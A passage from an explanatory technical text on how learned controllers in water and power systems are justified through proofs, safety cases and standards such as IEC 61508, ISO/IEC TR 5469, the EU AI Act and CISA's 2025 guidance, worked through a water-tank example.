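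Before each switch, someone or something must check that the new controller's proof covers the plant's current state. If the proof covers only starting levels between 2.5 and 3.6 metres and the tank is at 4.5 metres, the proof does not apply, and the old controller has to bring the level into that range first. Repeated switching can also be dangerous, as in the example of controllers A and B, unless all versions share a certificate or each one runs long enough for the plant to settle before the next takes over.

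Each proof also holds only while the plant stays within the range the proof covers. At the rate of wear assumed above, a proof that covers θ down to 0.8 would no longer apply after 100 hours, so a weekly update, every 168 hours, would come too late.

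## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A utility that has proved a property of its controller still has to convince an independent assessor or a regulator that the whole installation is safe. It usually does this with a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a document containing a claim about the system, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument. A theorem about the controller can be one piece of that evidence.

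### From a proof to a safety case

Suppose the water company claims that its tank never overflows. It has a proof that if the level starts in the safe set, the frozen policy keeps it at or below 5 metres. The proof is about an equation and a file of weights, so the company also needs evidence that the real sensor, pump and software match them.

The mathematics can show how good that evidence has to be. The policy stops the pump when the level is above 4 metres. If water enters only through the pump, the level stays at or below 5 metres with any pump that adds up to 3 metres an hour, three times as much as the strongest pump assumed so far. The company therefore hardly needs to measure the pump's effectiveness to rule out an overflow, but it does need to measure it to rule out an empty tank. With the usual pump, the level sensor could also read up to 1 metre too low without causing an overflow.

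| Part | What the overflow claim needs | How it could fail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Reads at most 1 metre low | Sticks at 3 metres | Calibration records, a second sensor of another type |
| Pump | Stops on command | Switch contacts weld together | Regular stop tests |
| Plant model | Pump adds at most 3 metres an hour | Someone installs a much larger pump | Measured filling rates |
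| Demand | No water flows in from elsewhere | Backflow from a higher tank | Pipe drawings, valve tests |
| Software build | The controller runs the verified weights in the right units | A technician loads an old file | A digital fingerprint of the installed file |
| Operators | Nobody leaves the pump running in manual mode | A distracted night shift | Training, an automatic return from manual mode |
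| Security | Nobody falsifies readings or commands | An intruder on the network | Access controls, attempted break-ins by hired testers |

"Never" is too strong a claim for a system with this many ways to fail. A realistic safety case gives a rate instead. Since the tank can't overflow while every assumption holds,

overflow rate ≤ sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail

If the sensor fails dangerously 0.01 times a year, the pump 0.005, the operators 0.002 and the software installation 0.001, the total is 0.018 a year, or one overflow in 56 years, even with a perfect proof. Adding a float switch that fails on one demand in 100 would reduce this to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, provided the switch shares no causes of failure with the rest. A better verifier would not lower either figure, but a second level sensor might, because the sensor accounts for more than half of the total.

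The sum leaves out cyberattacks because nobody has a credible yearly rate for them. Attackers choose when to attack, and one who can falsify the level reading may also be able to disable the alarm.

Standards can list what a safety case must cover more easily than they can define when its argument is good enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, but conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle, according to the preface to the standard's 2019 draft.

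### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The software part of IEC 61508, last revised in 2010, rates programming techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. A developer can still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it and agree the reasons with the assessor.

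The standard's entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns programs that work out how to recover from a fault. This is narrower than the blog post suggests, and it is unclear whether the entry covers a learned pump controller.

The standard also separates safety functions from ordinary control. At the tank, the float switch performs the safety function and the controller only runs the pump, so the controller needs no SIL. But IEC 61508 does not allow the company to claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for an ordinary control system. To claim a lower rate, the company has to develop the controller as a safety system, even if it has proved theorems about the network.

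Under this rule, the controller is credited with 0.088 failures a year. To meet the blackout target of 10⁻⁵ a year, independent protection may therefore fail on at most about one demand in 8,800, which is near the strict end of SIL 3.

### A classification for learned components

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition. It offers methods and examples rather than requirements, including a scheme that classifies AI by its role:

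| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in a safety function | A network that stops the pump at a high level |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no decisions in it | A network that checks whether the float switch has jammed |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A program that helps engineers design the overflow protection |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the float switch has to act |
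| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A demand forecast on a separate computer, used only for billing |

A second scale describes how well engineers can justify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II also needs other methods, such as additional verification. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

Verification can affect the class. According to TR 5469, engineers can sometimes analyse learned parameters after training and then apply the existing standards, as for Class I. The tank's two-neuron policy is a plausible candidate because engineers can read it as a line with two cut-offs. For large systems, TR 5469 describes formal verification as possible in part but "hardly possible" for the whole. This is compatible with the good results of recent verifiers, since those tools prove properties of a network and not of all the code around it.

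Shields fit well into this framework. TR 5469 describes conventional supervisors that keep an AI component within a safe envelope, and mentions barrier functions for plants that respond slowly. It warns that simple output limits are usually unsuitable for such plants, and that overly tight limits make the network merely imitate the limiter.

The report cites criteria that apply to any technology for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One is ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, a French abbreviation, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A learned controller could satisfy GAMAB by outperforming the present control room, even if it missed a target of one blackout in 100,000 years.

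A successor that includes requirements, TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The work also covers how security threats can affect safety, according to a BSI scope statement.

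### The December 2025 guidance for operators

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and eight other government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and drive physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and changes no legal duties.

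Its firmest advice is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". One reason it gives is that large language models (LLMs) can produce plausible but false information. A small pump network doesn't produce text, so it is debatable how far this advice applies to it. But the same passage warns more generally that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own.

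For direct control, the agencies recommend limiting AI that acts without a human in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, as an adaptive controller does, they advise safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. Human intervention is practical for a tank that takes hours to overflow, but not for a cascade as fast as the Iberian one. Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have even less opportunity to intervene as AI displaces human labour.

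The agencies also want operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. The thresholds have to leave enough time for the fallback to work, which the Darmstadt heating controller's did not. Operators may lose the skills needed for manual control if AI normally does the work, so CISA and its partners recommend training to maintain them.

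They define model drift as a loss of accuracy when a plant produces data unlike the training data. They advise logging inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds and validating models regularly. For an adaptive controller, the log should also include the parameters, because they can drift while the tank level still looks steady, as in the earlier example of waves.

### Nuclear regulators and the EU AI Act

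The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They say the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The paper builds on existing nuclear engineering principles but is not a licensing rule.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. As adopted in 2024, it classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to be used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails.

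The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, a learned overflow alarm would be high-risk, but the learned controller that runs the pump might not be, even though it could do more damage.

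Suppliers must ensure that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup systems can provide part of the robustness. If a system continues to learn after sale, the supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. For critical infrastructure, suppliers assess their own compliance, without an outside body. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

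### Whether any text sets an error bound

None of these texts gives a numerical error bound for a learned controller. IEC 61508 sets failure rates for safety functions and limits the safety credit given to ordinary control systems, but the same numbers apply whether or not a system uses AI. The AI Act does not define "appropriate" numerically.

The December 2025 guidance includes a worked example about predicting faults in an industrial generator. It sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and an 80 percent limit on network bandwidth use, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

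According to TR 5469, part of the difficulty is that statistical testing gives only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound. Verifiers give hard bounds, but not on how often the installation fails. The report therefore derives the acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system.

Letting each company set its own tolerances is sensible, because the same tank controller might supply a hospital in one town and a golf course in another. But assessors then have little to compare a tolerance with, since two companies could install identical controllers, set tolerances that differ by a factor of 100, and both follow the guidance.

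### When a change needs new approval

Under IEC 61508, engineers begin a modification with an impact analysis, which identifies the parts of the system the change could affect. They then reverify those parts and, if the effect is wide enough, revalidate the whole system. TR 5469 keeps this procedure for AI and adds that developers should plan for change from the start, for instance with a protocol that specifies what triggers a model update and which checks follow.

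*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, extends version control from programs to training data and the development of the algorithm. A company that retrains its network on last winter's data has therefore made a change, even if the code is the same. For a verified controller, the record should also include the property proved, the input region the proof covers and the version of the verifier. Without this record, the company might not be able to tell after an overflow whether its proof applied to the weights that were running.

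A change to the plant can matter as much as a change to the controller. In the earlier shield example, a stronger pump made the old limits unsafe even though the software had not changed. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the data a model receives.

North American grid operators must also follow CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the grid. Version 4 requires a utility to record a baseline for each covered computer system, including its custom software, and to authorise and document any change from that baseline. The utility must identify which security controls a change could affect before making it, and check those controls afterwards. At the most critical sites, it must also test the change beforehand.

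These checks concern security, so an update could pass all of them and still make the grid unstable. The listed items include software but not its parameters, so whether new neural network weights count as a change to the baseline is open to interpretation. A cautious utility would treat them as a change.

A controller that adapts every hour makes up to 8,760 changes a year, too many to approve separately. The company could instead seek approval for the range of permitted parameters, using the previous section's proof that the tank is safe for every p and q in that range. Adaptation inside the range would then be normal operation, and only a change to the range, the update program or the plant would need a new assessment.

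The AI Act can accommodate this arrangement. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the supplier determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system learns after sale. TR 5469 likewise includes "explicitly planned continuous changes" in what change management should cover.

Its example classification is stricter, however, and permits learning during operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The adaptive tank controller affects how often the float switch has to act, which is the report's example of level C, so its learning would have to stop before installation. Elsewhere the report says only that engineers should consider such systems "very carefully" at levels A to C. An assessor would reject the adaptive controller under the classification but might accept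 it under this looser wording, given the proof for all permitted parameters.

The IET proposes regular audits of models that change and compares the problem to dynamic risk assessment, in which workers review the hazards just before starting a job. For an hourly controller, a program would have to do that review, for example by checking before every command that p and q are within their approved limits.

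### Whether learning belongs in safety functions

The main argument for keeping learning out of safety functions is simplicity. Analog Devices lists AI's complexity among the main objections and adds that non-determinism is hard to accept in safety work. It cites computer scientist Tony Hoare's distinction between a design so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies and one so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies.

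The complexity objection is reasonable for a large network, but a frozen network is normally deterministic, and a verifier can rule out specific faults in it. The objections are stronger against a controller that keeps learning. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines the evidence, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. A proof that covers all permitted parameters addresses this problem, but only for the property proved. The float switch loses almost nothing by excluding learning, because a network could improve little on comparing a water level with a threshold.

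The IET takes a middle position, expecting many applications to need a deterministic, rule-based layer that prevents the AI from acting outside safe limits. Learning can then improve efficiency while engineers justify the safety of the much simpler rule-based layer. The IET also notes that AI may increase the number of demands on this protection.

This arrangement works best if the plant has a safe state that is easy to reach. The tank's protection can stop the pump, and the town then has hours of water left. A power grid has no comparable safe state, and in the Iberian blackout, disconnecting equipment made the collapse worse. The protective layer for a large grid's voltage controller would itself have to be a good voltage controller, which is much harder to build and prove safe than a pump shutoff.

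Others worry that current standards keep out systems that would make plants safer. IET comes closest to this view, acknowledging that safety standards have deterred the use of AI and arguing that AI may decide more reliably than existing solutions where people are prone to error. The Analog Devices post also says the benefits may become large enough to force a change in the guidance. Neither source supports its claim with failure rates from an operating plant. Spain's wait for new voltage-control requirements shows that slow approval can do harm, though that case involved conventional technology.

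Pendleton and colleagues have the opposite concern, that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than safeguards can be built. Both concerns can be valid, because strict standards for safety functions do little to slow the adoption of AI in ordinary control.

The Analog Devices post quotes a passage of IEC 61508 that suggests a possible compromise: AI can efficiently support supervisory actions "in diverse channels of a system". At the tank, a learned detector could be able to stop the pump but not to prevent the float switch from stopping it. If the float switch misses one overfilling in 100 and the detector independently misses one in 10, only one overfilling in 1,000 would get past both. The company could still base its safety case on the float switch alone, so the detector would need no SIL.

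The detector can also cause harm by wrongly stopping the pump. If it does so for four hours while demand is high, the level falls from 3 metres to 0.6 metres, below the 1-metre limit. The company would therefore have to limit how long the detector can keep the pump off, or let the low-level float switch restart it.
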